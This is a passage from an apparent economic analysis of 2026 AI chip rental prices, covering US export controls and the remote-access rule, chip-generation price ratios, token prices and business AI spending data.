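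A ban on exporting chips instead lowers rental prices by adding supply. Suppose a Chinese company was about to buy 2,000 new chips for a data centre in China. If the US bans the sale, NVIDIA sells the chips to cloud companies elsewhere, which raises the number for rent from 10,000 to 12,000 and lowers the price from $3 to $2. The price takes months to fall because the new owners have to install the chips first. The Chinese company may also rent 2,000 chips abroad, which would bring the price back up to $3. Export bans therefore tend to create demand for offshore rentals, which a ban on tenants later removes.

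US export policy had loosened and then tightened earlier in the year. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, made it easier to sell H200s to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. On 31 May, BIS issued guidance that firms headquartered in China need a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

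The May guidance probably had little to do with the second fall, although it came out one day after the B200's rental price peaked. The guidance confirmed a 2023 requirement, and H200 and H100 rents were already falling. It covered buying chips, so any Chinese subsidiary that took it seriously had more reason to rent them.

### What the remote-access rule covers

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could legally rent one in another country. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The gap was well known. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the Biden administration's chip export rule, the researcher Lennart Heim pointed out that companies could still use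 chips in places like Malaysia by logging in from elsewhere.

The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips when the seller knows that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to certain companies. Those companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies wherever the data centre is located. BIS decides applications case by case.

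The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or a social media user sees next. Chinese internet companies can therefore keep renting chips for some of their work. Companies that train large models or run chatbots can't use the exemption.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its arithmetic speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 this is:

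989 × 16 = 15,824

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives a matching figure, equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. The threshold then works out as follows:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | about 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 330 |

A B300 does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast as a B200, so about 220 B300s would reach the threshold if BIS counts a chip's speed in its fastest format. These clusters are small for a frontier lab. A cluster of 330 B200s draws about 0.7 megawatts, while a single deal with a lab can cover 50 or 100 megawatts.

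Providers can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. They also can't import chips for one purpose and later rent them to a Chinese company without a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

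Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". This seriously threatens providers that expect to buy NVIDIA's next generation of chips. Some may drop Chinese customers before the deadline because the rule also includes what Morrison Foerster calls contestable claims about the legality of earlier rentals.

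### Data centres in Southeast Asia

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers diversion especially likely in these countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

The two parts affect different companies. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for new chips even if all its customers are Japanese. An American company can send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without one, but needs a licence if it plans to rent 1,000 B200s there to a Chinese lab. Singapore's Megaspeed could face both requirements. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the company is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips.

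The shipping requirement works like an export ban. If a Malaysian company can't get a licence, NVIDIA can sell the chips to an American company instead, which raises supply in the United States and lowers it in Malaysia by the same amount. Worldwide, only the loss of Chinese tenants leaves more chips for other renters.

Some of those tenants' demand will return indirectly. A Chinese lab that can't rent enough chips to serve foreign users may release its model openly, and an American cloud company can then run it for the same users on the same number of chips. Demand for training is harder to replace this way, because another company is unlikely to rent a cluster to finish a Chinese lab's training run. Other tenants may hide their ownership or rent just under the threshold.

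### The dispute over the effect

BIS did not estimate how much computing power the rule affects, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes. Companies that track or rent out chips disagree about the rule's effect. SemiAnalysis expects suppliers to redirect chips from Asia to the United States, increasing the supply there, according to an article in The Information quoted by Parekh.

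TechCrunch's *The most important indicator in AI hasn't turned red yet*, published on 3 December 2026, reports three more views. Ornn saw a one-time dip in on-demand prices, Silicon Data saw no effect on demand, and the head of one neocloud estimated that about 1 gigawatt of capacity might return to the market.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Excluding a fixed group of customers should lower the price once, as Ornn describes, rather than start a long decline. SemiAnalysis and the neocloud's chief were talking about chips that may arrive later. Silicon Data may have seen no change in demand because the 90 days had barely begun and tenants had not yet left. Its indexes also measure different things from Ornn's, so one could show a small dip that the other missed.

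Of these, only Ornn's dip is a fall in prices attributed to the rule. The rule's effect is hard to separate from other causes, because SpaceX cut its rental prices in the same weeks and prices were already falling before the rule came out.

### What 1 gigawatt could do to prices

One gigawatt would be a large addition for any single provider, equal to almost 60 percent of the power CoreWeave had running in the third quarter of 2026. At 50 megawatts for about 24,000 Blackwell chips, one gigawatt would run about 480,000 of them, with the computing power of 1.2 million H100s.

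The world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. If it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would have reached about 36 million by December. The freed capacity would be about 3.3 percent of that, or less if many of the chips were older models that do less work per watt. At the same growth rate, the world adds that much capacity in less than two weeks.

The effect on prices depends on the elasticity of demand and on how owners rent out the freed chips. The constant-elasticity formula, rearranged, gives:

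new price ÷ old price = (new supply ÷ old supply)^(−1 ÷ elasticity)

Supply here means the chips available to customers the rule doesn't exclude. If owners spread the 1.2 million H100-equivalents across the whole market, supply grows from 34.8 million to 36 million, or 3.4 percent. If hourly rentals make up a tenth of the world's stock and owners offer all 1.2 million by the hour, hourly supply grows from 3.6 million to 4.8 million, or 33 percent.

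| How owners rent out the freed chips | Price change, elasticity 0.5 | Price change, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread across the whole market | −7% | −2% |
| A quarter by the hour, the rest on long contracts | −15% | −4% |
| All by the hour | −44% | −13% |

The first row treats every chip in the world as part of one market with one price, which understates the effect on chips that are for rent. The last row probably overstates the effect, because an owner who had been renting a large cluster to one Chinese company would usually look for another long-term tenant first and rent only the remainder by the hour. On these assumptions, the middle row is the most plausible, though nobody has measured the elasticity or the share of chips that rent by the hour.

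The estimate of 1 gigawatt may itself be wrong. Suppose Chinese companies rent 2 gigawatts outside China. If 90 percent of that is in clusters above the threshold, 70 percent of the remainder is not for recommender systems, and BIS refuses licences for 80 percent of what is left, the rule frees:

2 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = about 1 gigawatt

If BIS refused only 40 percent, the rule would free half as much. Licensing decisions could therefore matter as much as the rule's wording. Few applicants could have received a decision by early December.

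### Whether the rule can explain the autumn fall

The rule was public for only a few days before it took effect, and rents for all three chips had already peaked.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-October 2026 | B300 rent peaks |
| 8 November | B200 rent peaks |
| 9 November | Press report that NVIDIA is limiting rentals to Chinese customers |
| 11 November | H200 rent peaks |
| 15 and 16 November | BIS announces the rule and files it for public inspection |
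| 19 November | The rule takes effect |
| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for existing providers to get a licence |

Some companies may have reacted early. Wiley's note calls the rule "long-awaited", and Morrison Foerster describes some of its changes as generally anticipated and others as a surprise. But people had expected some restriction of this kind for a long time, so that expectation can't explain why rents turned in a particular week. There seems to be no public report of a leak before mid-October.

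NVIDIA's own limits are a better candidate. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that NVIDIA's cloud partners had to rent at least 51 percent of their chips to non-Chinese customers. A provider that had rented 8,000 of its 10,000 chips to Chinese companies would have to move 3,100 of them to other customers. Partners presumably learned of the quota before the press did, so they could have started offering chips to other customers before the B200's price peaked.

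This could explain the B200 and H200 peaks, which came one day before and two days after Downing's article. The B300 peaked more than three weeks earlier. The quota could explain that peak too only if NVIDIA had told its partners by mid-October and they had freed mostly B300s. Both are possible but not established.

Chinese companies may also have rushed to rent chips before the rule came out. Data centres already serving Chinese companies at that point got 90 days to apply for a licence, so companies that expected the rule had reason to sign a rental early. A rush would fit the rise in the B200's rental price to its peak on 8 November, but not the fall in the B300's price over the same weeks.

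The B200's price fell 8.8 percent between 8 and 23 November. If the fall was steady, about 4 percent came before BIS announced the rule and about 5 percent after, so the rule could have caused at most about half of it.

The rule also doesn't easily explain why the B300's rent fell nearly three times as much as the B200's. The rule covers all five chips and sets its limit in terms of processing performance, so a Chinese company can't get around it by renting older ones. If the rule were the main cause, rents for different chips should have dropped by similar percentages, unless Chinese companies rented an unusually large share of the B300s.

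The rule could favour an older chip in one way, by letting Chinese companies rent more total memory. A company that wants to stay under the threshold can rent about 760 H200s, with 107 terabytes of memory, or 330 B200s, with 60 terabytes. The H200s could hold larger models, or more copies of the same one. The rebound in the H200's price in late November is consistent with this, but one week of data on such a volatile price is weak evidence.

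Prices in China are a further check, because a rule that shuts some customers out should raise the price they pay for the remaining supply while other customers' prices fall. Downing reports that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million by 9 November. This suggests that Chinese buyers were finding it harder to get chips, although a crackdown on smuggling would also have raised the price, without freeing any rental capacity.

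Comparing rents by region would give a stronger test, because owners in Southeast Asia should lose tenants first. If rents for large clusters fell in Malaysia before they fell for similar clusters in Texas, the rule or NVIDIA's quota would be a likely cause. If they fell in Texas first, another cause would be more likely. The period before 17 February offers a second test, because providers without a licence will then have to replace their Chinese tenants or risk losing access to new chips.

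## Shifts of demand between newer and older chips

The rent on one kind of chip can fall while total demand for computing holds steady, because renters can switch to another kind. If new chips become too expensive for the work they do, or if a smaller model is good enough, some customers move to older chips. Rents on the new chips then fall while rents on the old ones hold or rise. Prices moved this way in mid-October 2026 and again in the last week of November. In May they moved the opposite way. In June every chip with a reported price got cheaper, and a shift between chips cannot explain that.

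### When the newer chip is cheaper

Suppose a newer chip does k times as much of a task in an hour as an older one. The newer chip is cheaper for that task whenever:

newer chip's rent ÷ older chip's rent < k

Cheah recalls that sellers made a similar comparison in 2023, when they pitched the H100 as having three times the power of an A100 for twice the purchase price. GMI Cloud, a rental company, applies the rule to its own prices. Its H100s start at $2.00 an hour and its B200s at $4.00, so a B200 has to do about twice the work of an H100 to be worth renting. The company adds that a customer who needs fast responses may choose the B200 anyway.

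In late November, a B200 rented for $9.07 on Ornn's index, 1.39 times the H200's $6.53. The B200 was therefore cheaper for any task it did more than 1.39 times as fast as the H200.

Generating text with a large model is one such task, since it depends mainly on memory speed. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), a server with eight B200s can read 64 terabytes a second from memory, 1.67 times the 38.4 terabytes a second of a server with eight H200s. SemiAnalysis also tested both chips on Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, in the same 4-bit format. It updates these results continuously, so they have no fixed date. The table combines the test results with the late-November rents.

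| Tokens per second for each user | B200 output (tokens per second per chip) | H200 output (tokens per second per chip) | k | B200 cost per million tokens | H200 cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1,588 | 821 | 1.93 | $1.59 | $2.21 |
| 61 | 1,178 | 673 | 1.75 | $2.14 | $2.70 |
| 77 | 824 | 530 | 1.55 | $3.06 | $3.42 |

The B200 was cheaper at every speed, although its advantage shrank from 28 percent to 11 percent as replies got faster. The H200's rent would have had to drop to between $4.69 and $5.83 to match the B200's cost.

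Older chips do much better on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token. Ornn calculated what a million output tokens cost at the rents of 1 September 2026:

| Chip | Chip fully busy | Ornn's base case |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.12 | $0.29 |
| H100 | $0.27 | $0.64 |
| H200 | $0.35 | $0.98 |
| B200 | $0.15 | $0.47 |

The six-year-old A100 was the cheapest of the four. Ornn warns that the A100 and H100 results come from different software setups, which could account for part of the gap between those two chips. The A100's cost advantage over the B200 probably grew during the autumn. The B200's rent rose by about a third between early September and late November, so the A100's rent would have had to rise by about two thirds for the two to cost the same.

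The H200 was the worst choice for this model, and it also looked expensive next to the H100. On 28 November it rented for 2.3 times as much as an H100, according to prices EconoTimes reported. In NVIDIA's own test, on a model that suits the H200, it did 1.9 times the work of an H100, while Ornn's costs imply only about 1.1 times. The renters who paid $6.88 for an H200 probably needed more memory than an H100 has and couldn't find a B200.

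Training depends more on arithmetic, which was cheaper on H100s by late November. A B200 does 16-bit arithmetic about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 but rented for 3.2 times as much, so the same amount of arithmetic cost roughly 30 percent less on H100s. In early September, a B200 had rented for only 2.1 times as much, which made arithmetic cheaper on B200s. These comparisons use peak speeds, however, and a large training run could still cost less on B200s if they spent less time waiting for data from each other.

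### How a shift changes the price ratio

Renters have different values of k. A company with a very large model might have a k of 4, meaning it gets four times as much work from a B200 as from an H200, and would keep renting B200s until they cost four times as much. A company with a smaller model and a k of 1.5 would switch to H200s once the price ratio passed 1.5. If both could switch freely, the ratio would settle near the k of the renters who find the two chips equally good value. It would rise when new chips were scarce and fall when smaller models became good enough for more of the work.

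Suppose 10,000 B200s and 10,000 H100s are for rent by the hour, the elasticity of demand for each is 1, and a B200 does the work of two H100s. If a customer moves a job from 500 B200s to 1,000 H100s, demand and rent both fall 5 percent for B200s and rise 10 percent for H100s.

If that customer had cancelled the job instead, the B200's rent would still have fallen 5 percent, but the H100's would have stayed the same. A drop in the newer chip's rent is therefore weak evidence of a shift unless the older chip's rent goes up.

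### The generation premium in each episode

The table gives the price ratio at the start and end of each period. The first two rows and the June row use prices from Ornn's index, and the November rows use the implied prices from EconoTimes.

| Period | Chips | Ratio at start | Ratio at end | Rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to late April 2026 | B200 to H200 | About 1.1 | About 1.6 | Both rose, the B200's more |
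| Early to late May 2026 | B200 to H200 | Below 0.9 | About 1.5 | H200's fell, B200's rose |
| Late May to 21 June 2026 | B200 to H100 | About 2.1 | About 1.5 | Both fell, the B200's more |
| Week to 28 November 2026 | B300 to B200 | 1.27 | 1.14 | B300's fell, B200's rose |
| Week to 28 November 2026 | B200 to H200 | 1.52 | 1.38 | Both rose, the H200's more |

In dollars, the B200's premium over the H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80 by late April, close to its level when the B200 reached the market in September 2025, as Tunguz notes. At the November ratio of 1.1, the B200 was a bargain for almost any large model, so renters had good reason to switch from the H200. The premium then widened as the rule predicts, and the ratio stopped near the bottom of the range of k that SemiAnalysis measured on Kimi. But the H200's rent was rising too. New H200 customers outnumbered any who left for the B200,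 so the wider premium indicated strong demand for both chips and a stronger preference for the B200.

The H200's rental price fell in May, apparently because demand shifted to newer chips. BeInCrypto, citing Ornn, attributes the fall to this shift, with Blackwell chips renting at premium prices while Hopper chips, including the H200, became easier to find. A general drop in demand would also have lowered the rental price of the B200, a Blackwell chip, but that price kept rising until 30 May.

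However, the H100's rent rose until 25 May, which is hard to reconcile with customers leaving Hopper for Blackwell. The H100 is older and slower than the H200, so those customers should have abandoned it at least as quickly. The fall in the H200's rent is easier to explain as the end of a brief price spike.

In June, the H100's rent fell slightly and the B200's fell further. New Blackwell deliveries or weaker demand explain a fall in both rents better than a move to older chips, which would be expected to raise the H100's rent. By 7 September, the ratio of the B200's rent to the H100's was back at 2.1.

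The start of the third fall best fits a shift of demand to older chips. The B300's rent peaked in mid-October at about $14.30. The B200 had not yet reached its peak of $9.95, so the B300 cost at least 1.44 times as much. SemiAnalysis also tested the B300 on Kimi, and interpolating between the results gives an output about 1.3 times the B200's. Customers running a model like Kimi could therefore save money by moving to B200s. Over the next three weeks, the B300's rent fell while the B200's and H200's rose.

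Not every B300 renter had this reason to leave. SemiAnalysis tested a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and measured up to 2.83 times as much output per chip from a rack of B300-class chips as from a rack of B200-class chips, because the extra memory allowed a more efficient setup. New B300 deliveries could have produced the same price pattern if demand for the older chips was growing fast enough to hide the effect on their prices.

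A shift of demand between chips can't explain the period between 11 and 23 November, when rents for all three chips were falling. The following week, when only the B300's rent fell, is also weaker evidence of a shift than it seems. The B300's premium over the B200 had already shrunk to 27 percent, roughly what its extra output on Kimi was worth, and it ended the week at 14 percent. By then, a customer with that kind of work would have saved money by moving to the B300.

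EconoTimes suggests that people may have expected B300s to become easier to get and that B200s may have been scarcer in the short term, but it has not confirmed either cause. An expected increase in B300 supply would explain why the B300's premium fell below the value of its extra output.

The H100's rental price is another reason to doubt a broad move to older chips. The H100 was by far the cheapest of the four, but its price rose only 2.1 percent that week. It also seems not to have risen in the autumn. Ornn's price was $3.28 on 7 September and the implied price on 28 November was $2.95, while the B200's price rose about 40 percent. The two H100 prices may come from different indexes, but there is no sign that customers moved to the H100 in large numbers, even though it had become good value for some work.

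### What stops renters from switching

Some models are too large for a single server of older chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,400 GB at half a byte each. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory and eight H200s have 1,128 GB, so neither server can hold the model. Eight B200s have about 1,440 GB, which leaves almost no room for users' data, and eight B300s have about 2,140 GB. A renter could spread the model over several older servers, but data moves more slowly between servers than within one. SemiAnalysis found that Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) struggle to run K3 at all.

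Long requests have a similar effect even when the model fits in the chip's memory, because the chip must also store data it has already processed for each user. SemiAnalysis' test of coding agents replays real sessions with a median input of 140,000 tokens. In one version, using the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5, a B300 did 12 times as much work per dollar as an H100. That calculation used the cost of owning the chips, not renting them. In late November, a B300 rented for only 3.7 times as much as an H100, so the H100's rent would have had to be far lower for it to compete for this work.

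A chip's output also depends on how it is connected to other chips. A standard B200 server links eight chips, while NVIDIA's larger rack system links 72 chips of the same generation. On the model DeepSeek R1, SemiAnalysis measured up to 4.4 times as much output per chip from the rack when each user received 125 tokens a second. On another model, MiniMax M3, the eight-chip servers did better because the rack's routing software couldn't keep up. Two renters can therefore get very different amounts of work from a B200, and neither can use the other's result to choose k.

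Software can change k more than hardware does. Blackwell chips have circuits for NVFP4, a 4-bit number format, which Hopper chips lack. In SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, a token cost 2.7 to almost 3 times as much on an H200 as on a B200 using NVFP4. If a B200 costs about 1.4 times as much per hour to own, as SemiAnalysis' other Kimi figures imply, k was about 4. Tech Edition (2025) reported the same ratio in October for the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3.

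In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · B200 · Precision Comparison*, most of the gain on Kimi came from the format. A B200 produced 1,057 tokens a second in the new format and 344 in the older one. But in SemiAnalysis' comparison with the H200, the B200 produced 1,178 tokens a second in the older format at a similar speed per user. Either software improvements had more than tripled the B200's output or the settings differed. A renter who relied on the slower result would have thought the H200 was the better choice, because its 673 tokens a second is almost twice 344.

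Which chip is the better value also depends on the speed users expect. In SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H100 FP8 on MiniMax-M2.5*, the B200's advantage per dollar over the H100 grew from 4.0 times at 22 tokens a second per user to 8.2 times at 110. Against the H200 on Kimi, its advantage shrank as speed increased. A company that can wait overnight for results may therefore get good value from an older chip that would be unsuitable for a live chatbot, but it has to test this on its own model.

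Electricity costs have little influence on whether renters choose H200s or B200s. CodeSOTA's April 2026 comparison, *H200 vs B200*, lists the H200 at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000. If one B200 does the work of 1.75 H200s (k = 1.75), the H200s draw about 1,225 watts for the same work. The extra 225 watts cost about 2 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Owners who have run out of power instead compare chips by the rent they earn per kilowatt. At the rents of 28 November, and counting only the chips' own power, B200s earned $9.52 an hour per kilowatt, H200s earned $9.83, and H100s, which draw the same 700 watts each as H200s, earned $4.21. An owner with a full data centre could more than double its income, before paying for the new servers, by replacing H100s with B200s, but would gain nothing by replacing H200s. If many owners removed H100s for this reason, fewer would be left to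 rent, which would support H100 rents even without new demand.

Some older buildings can't supply the power or cooling that a rack of new chips needs, so old chips stay in them. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* lists power constraints and legacy infrastructure as reasons old chips still make money.

### What customers use older chips for

정 lists live inference, fine-tuning (adapting an existing model) and training small and medium-sized models as uses of the H100. Digital Citizen (2026), a consumer technology site, adds image generation, data processing and embeddings (lists of numbers that let software search text by meaning). These uses are plausible, but neither source gives data on how many hours customers spend on each.

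Ornn expects demand to grow for work that can wait, such as long-running agents, large batches of evaluations and reinforcement learning. It argues that customers will send this work to whichever chip is cheapest, including old ones. SemiAnalysis' results suggest that this won't hold for all agents, because one that reads 140,000 tokens of code with a large model needs a lot of memory even if nobody is waiting for the answer. Ornn's argument is stronger for a batch of short requests to a model like gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single A100.

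Contracts are better evidence than lists of possible uses that customers value old chips. CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip came out. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, said in November 2025 that when a batch of H100s came off contract, a customer immediately took it at 95 percent of the original price. In August 2026, he told investors that pricing for older chips was "at or above where it was years ago". NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, has said that A100s sold six years ago are still running at full capacity. Both executives benefit when investors believe that chips last, and the size and price of the A100 contract aren't public. But a customer did commit to using a 2020 chip for about three more years.

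### Why A100 rents rose

Ornn's figures show a clear increase in demand for the A100. Between 1 March and 1 September 2026, its spot price rose 20 percent and the share of listed A100s in use rose from 74 to 90 percent, even though on-demand providers listed 13 percent more of them. Customers were therefore renting about 37 percent more A100s at a higher price. The A100 could have lasting uses for which newer chips are no cheaper. The increase could also come from customers who wanted a Blackwell chip and couldn't get one.

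Under one reading, the A100 has lasting uses, so its rental price should hold when new chips become plentiful. Under the other, customers rent it only because new chips are scarce, so they will leave once the shortage ends.

Long-term rental prices seem to support the explanation that older chips stay useful. Ornn's five-year price for an A100 in August was 80 percent of its one-month price, compared with 60 percent for the H100, 54 percent for the B200 and 44 percent for the H200. The A100's implied rent for the fourth and fifth years was 74 percent of its one-month price, even though the chip would be more than eleven years old by the end of that period.

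But analysts at Ornn produced these prices, and nobody has to trade at them. The comparison with newer chips also makes the A100 look stronger than it is, because the shortage had raised its rent much less than theirs. The B200's steep discount for long terms mostly reflects how high its short-term rent had climbed. If its one-month price was near its spot price of $6.13 in late August, its five-year price was about $3.30, well above the $2.31 it rented for in early March.

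Demand clearly overflowed from newer chips to older ones in the summer. According to 정, companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips turned to the H100, and its rent rose 22 percent in the month to 7 September. China was an extreme case because the authorities cut off much of the supply of newer chips. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that the price of a five-year-old A100 server tripled to as much as $82,000 and that buyers were converting gaming cards for AI work. The A100's price rose because buyers had lost the alternatives, even though the chip was no more useful than before.

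Prices in autumn 2025 help to separate the two effects. Blackwell chips were cheap then and no shortage was holding up the A100's price, yet it still rented for about $1.65 an hour on average. This suggests that A100s still earn rent because they remain useful. But their rent had been falling gradually for years and rose only as newer chips sold out, so the increase in 2026 is more likely due to overflow demand from those chips.

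Ornn says its data don't establish that demand for open models caused the increase. A better test will come when customers can easily rent B200s again. If 90 percent of A100s are still in use then, the customers who arrived in 2026 had reasons to rent them other than the shortage of B200s. If the share drops back toward 74 percent while B200 rentals grow, most of those customers were waiting for a newer chip.

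## Cheaper tokens and more efficient models

A company that rents chips to sell AI output can't afford to pay more for a GPU-hour than it earns from the tokens produced in that hour. A fall in token prices could therefore lower the rent of every chip at once. Average token prices fell by about half in 2026, but customers used far more tokens and rents rose. Business spending on AI has hardly grown since August, which matters more as a warning about future rents than as an explanation of any past fall.

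### What a GPU-hour is worth to a seller

The most that a seller of tokens can pay for an hour on a chip is:

highest rent = tokens per hour × price per token − other costs

In SemiAnalysis's test of Kimi K2.6, a B200 produced 1,178 output tokens a second, or about 4.24 million an hour. Suppose, using invented dollar figures, that a seller charges $3 per million output tokens and spends $2 an hour on staff, software and other costs.

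| Case | Tokens per hour | Price per million | Revenue per hour | Highest rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.24 million | $3.00 | $12.72 | $10.72 |
| Price falls 49% | 4.24 million | $1.53 | $6.49 | $4.49 |
| Price falls 49%, output per chip rises 96% | 8.32 million | $1.53 | $12.72 | $10.72 |

The price cut lowers the highest rent by 58 percent, a larger percentage than the price itself falls, because the other costs stay the same. Doubling a chip's output is realistic because a new number format alone can triple a B200's output on Kimi.

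A seller keeps that gain only until its rivals catch up. BCG, a consultancy, argues that competition keeps token prices close to the cost of computing when customers can easily switch models. Any cloud company can serve an open model, so a faster way to run one soon lowers the price of its tokens. The marginal renter on the spot market may well be a company that serves open models. If so, spot rents depend more on the price of those models' tokens than on Anthropic's prices.

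### Tokens, spending and chip-hours

Cheaper tokens affect three totals, which can move in different directions. The first is the number of tokens customers use. The other two are:

spending = tokens used × price per token

chip-hours = tokens used ÷ tokens per chip-hour

After a 49 percent cut in the price per token, usage has to rise to 1 ÷ 0.51 = 1.96 times its previous level for spending to stay the same. The effect on chip-hours depends on why the price fell. If each chip now produces 1.96 times as many tokens, that usage takes the same number of chip-hours as before. If sellers have only accepted lower profits, it takes 96 percent more.

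People who expect cheaper tokens to increase demand for chips often cite the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption rose sharply after the Watt steam engine made coal use more efficient (Fortune, 2026). Demand for chips would rise in the same way if the elasticity of demand for tokens is above 1. The table shows the effect of a 49 percent price cut.

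| Elasticity | Tokens | Spending | Chip-hours, if efficiency caused the cut | Chip-hours, if lower profits caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +71% | −13% | −13% | +71% |
| 1 | +96% | 0% | 0% | +96% |
| 1.2 | +124% | +14% | +14% | +124% |

A price war therefore raises demand for chips even when customers spend less, at least until sellers run out of money to fund it.

Token prices fell in 2026 for several reasons. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices, customers moved to cheaper models, and more of the customers' tokens were cached. Caching stores text that a model has already processed, so reusing it takes much less computing. Cheaper models and caching usually reduce the chip time per token, while a price cut alone does not. Nobody outside the labs knows how much each change contributed.

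### Token prices and rents in 2026

Silicon Data's token index peaked at $2.07 per million tokens in late May and had fallen below $1 by late October. The company's index of B200 rental prices rose 28 percent between May and November.

Despite its name, Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* measures an average price per million tokens, not total spending. Fortune cited it in June as evidence that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. The doubling was probably in the average price, because customers were choosing more expensive models.

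The gap between rents and token prices widened in the autumn. Parekh reports that B200 rents rose 48 percent from late August while Anthropic's token prices fell 49 percent. To keep the same profit margin, a seller facing both changes would need each chip to produce:

1.48 ÷ 0.51 = 2.9 times as many tokens

According to Сизов, B200 rents on SemiAnalysis's index rose only 20 percent in the three months to early December. With that increase, the seller would need about 2.4 times as many.

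The indexes alone can't establish Phillips's conclusion that the cost of producing AI increasingly exceeds what companies can charge for it. Labs rent most of their chips on long contracts, so a rise in spot rents raises their costs slowly. The average token price also falls when customers reuse more cached text, which costs the seller little to process.

The size of the fall in Anthropic's prices is uncertain too. 许超 reports that Ornn's index of the prices Anthropic's customers pay fell from more than $1.70 per million tokens in mid-September to $0.83. But *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and spending software, that put Anthropic's price at only about $0.90 in early September. Much of the drop in Ornn's index may therefore come from how Ornn calculates it.

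### What businesses spent

Ramp tracks payments by more than 70,000 US businesses. The average price they paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in early September. Spending stopped growing even though token use kept rising.

| Month in 2026 | AI spending, all firms | Spending per employee, top 1% of spenders |
|---|---|---|
| August | About flat | Down nearly 10% |
| September | About flat | No figure |
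| October | Up 1.65% | Up 9% |
| November | Up 0.6% | Down |

The October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) and the November figures from *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026). Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips in late November that the companies using AI the most were slowing their spending the fastest. This matters because 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms in Ramp's data. If those businesses cut their spending by 10 percent and nobody else changed theirs, that revenue would fall 8 percent.

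The heaviest users' monthly spending per employee rebounded in October, so it did not decline steadily. This measure also includes subscriptions and rented GPUs, so it can fall while spending on tokens rises.

In September, Kharazian attributed the slowdown to both price cuts and customers choosing simpler models. Ramp's data showed the most advanced models' share of use falling from about 53 to 45 percent in a month. By December, he thought price cuts were the better explanation. Advanced models make up 25 percent of a typical firm's AI spending after the first month in which it spends $100, but 64 percent by month 21. That comparison shows how firms change as they gain experience, so it doesn't rule out a switch to cheaper models during the summer.

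Firms also seem to need less additional AI as they mature. A typical firm's AI spending grows 23.6 percent a month on average in its first year, but only 6.8 percent a month by the 18th month. Total spending could therefore slow even if token prices stopped falling, unless many new firms start using AI.

Ramp's corporate card data leave out direct deals with large companies and sales through cloud marketplaces, which bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, according to *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026). If Ramp's customers moved from cards to direct contracts as their bills grew, their spending would appear to stall.

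### OpenRouter's test of the paradox

OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from dozens of companies, recorded a similar slowdown. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens. Between early January and late November, paid token use grew 52-fold, spending grew 8.4-fold, and the average price per token fell 84 percent. Even if the price fell only because each token used less chip time, chip-hours would still have grown 8.4-fold.

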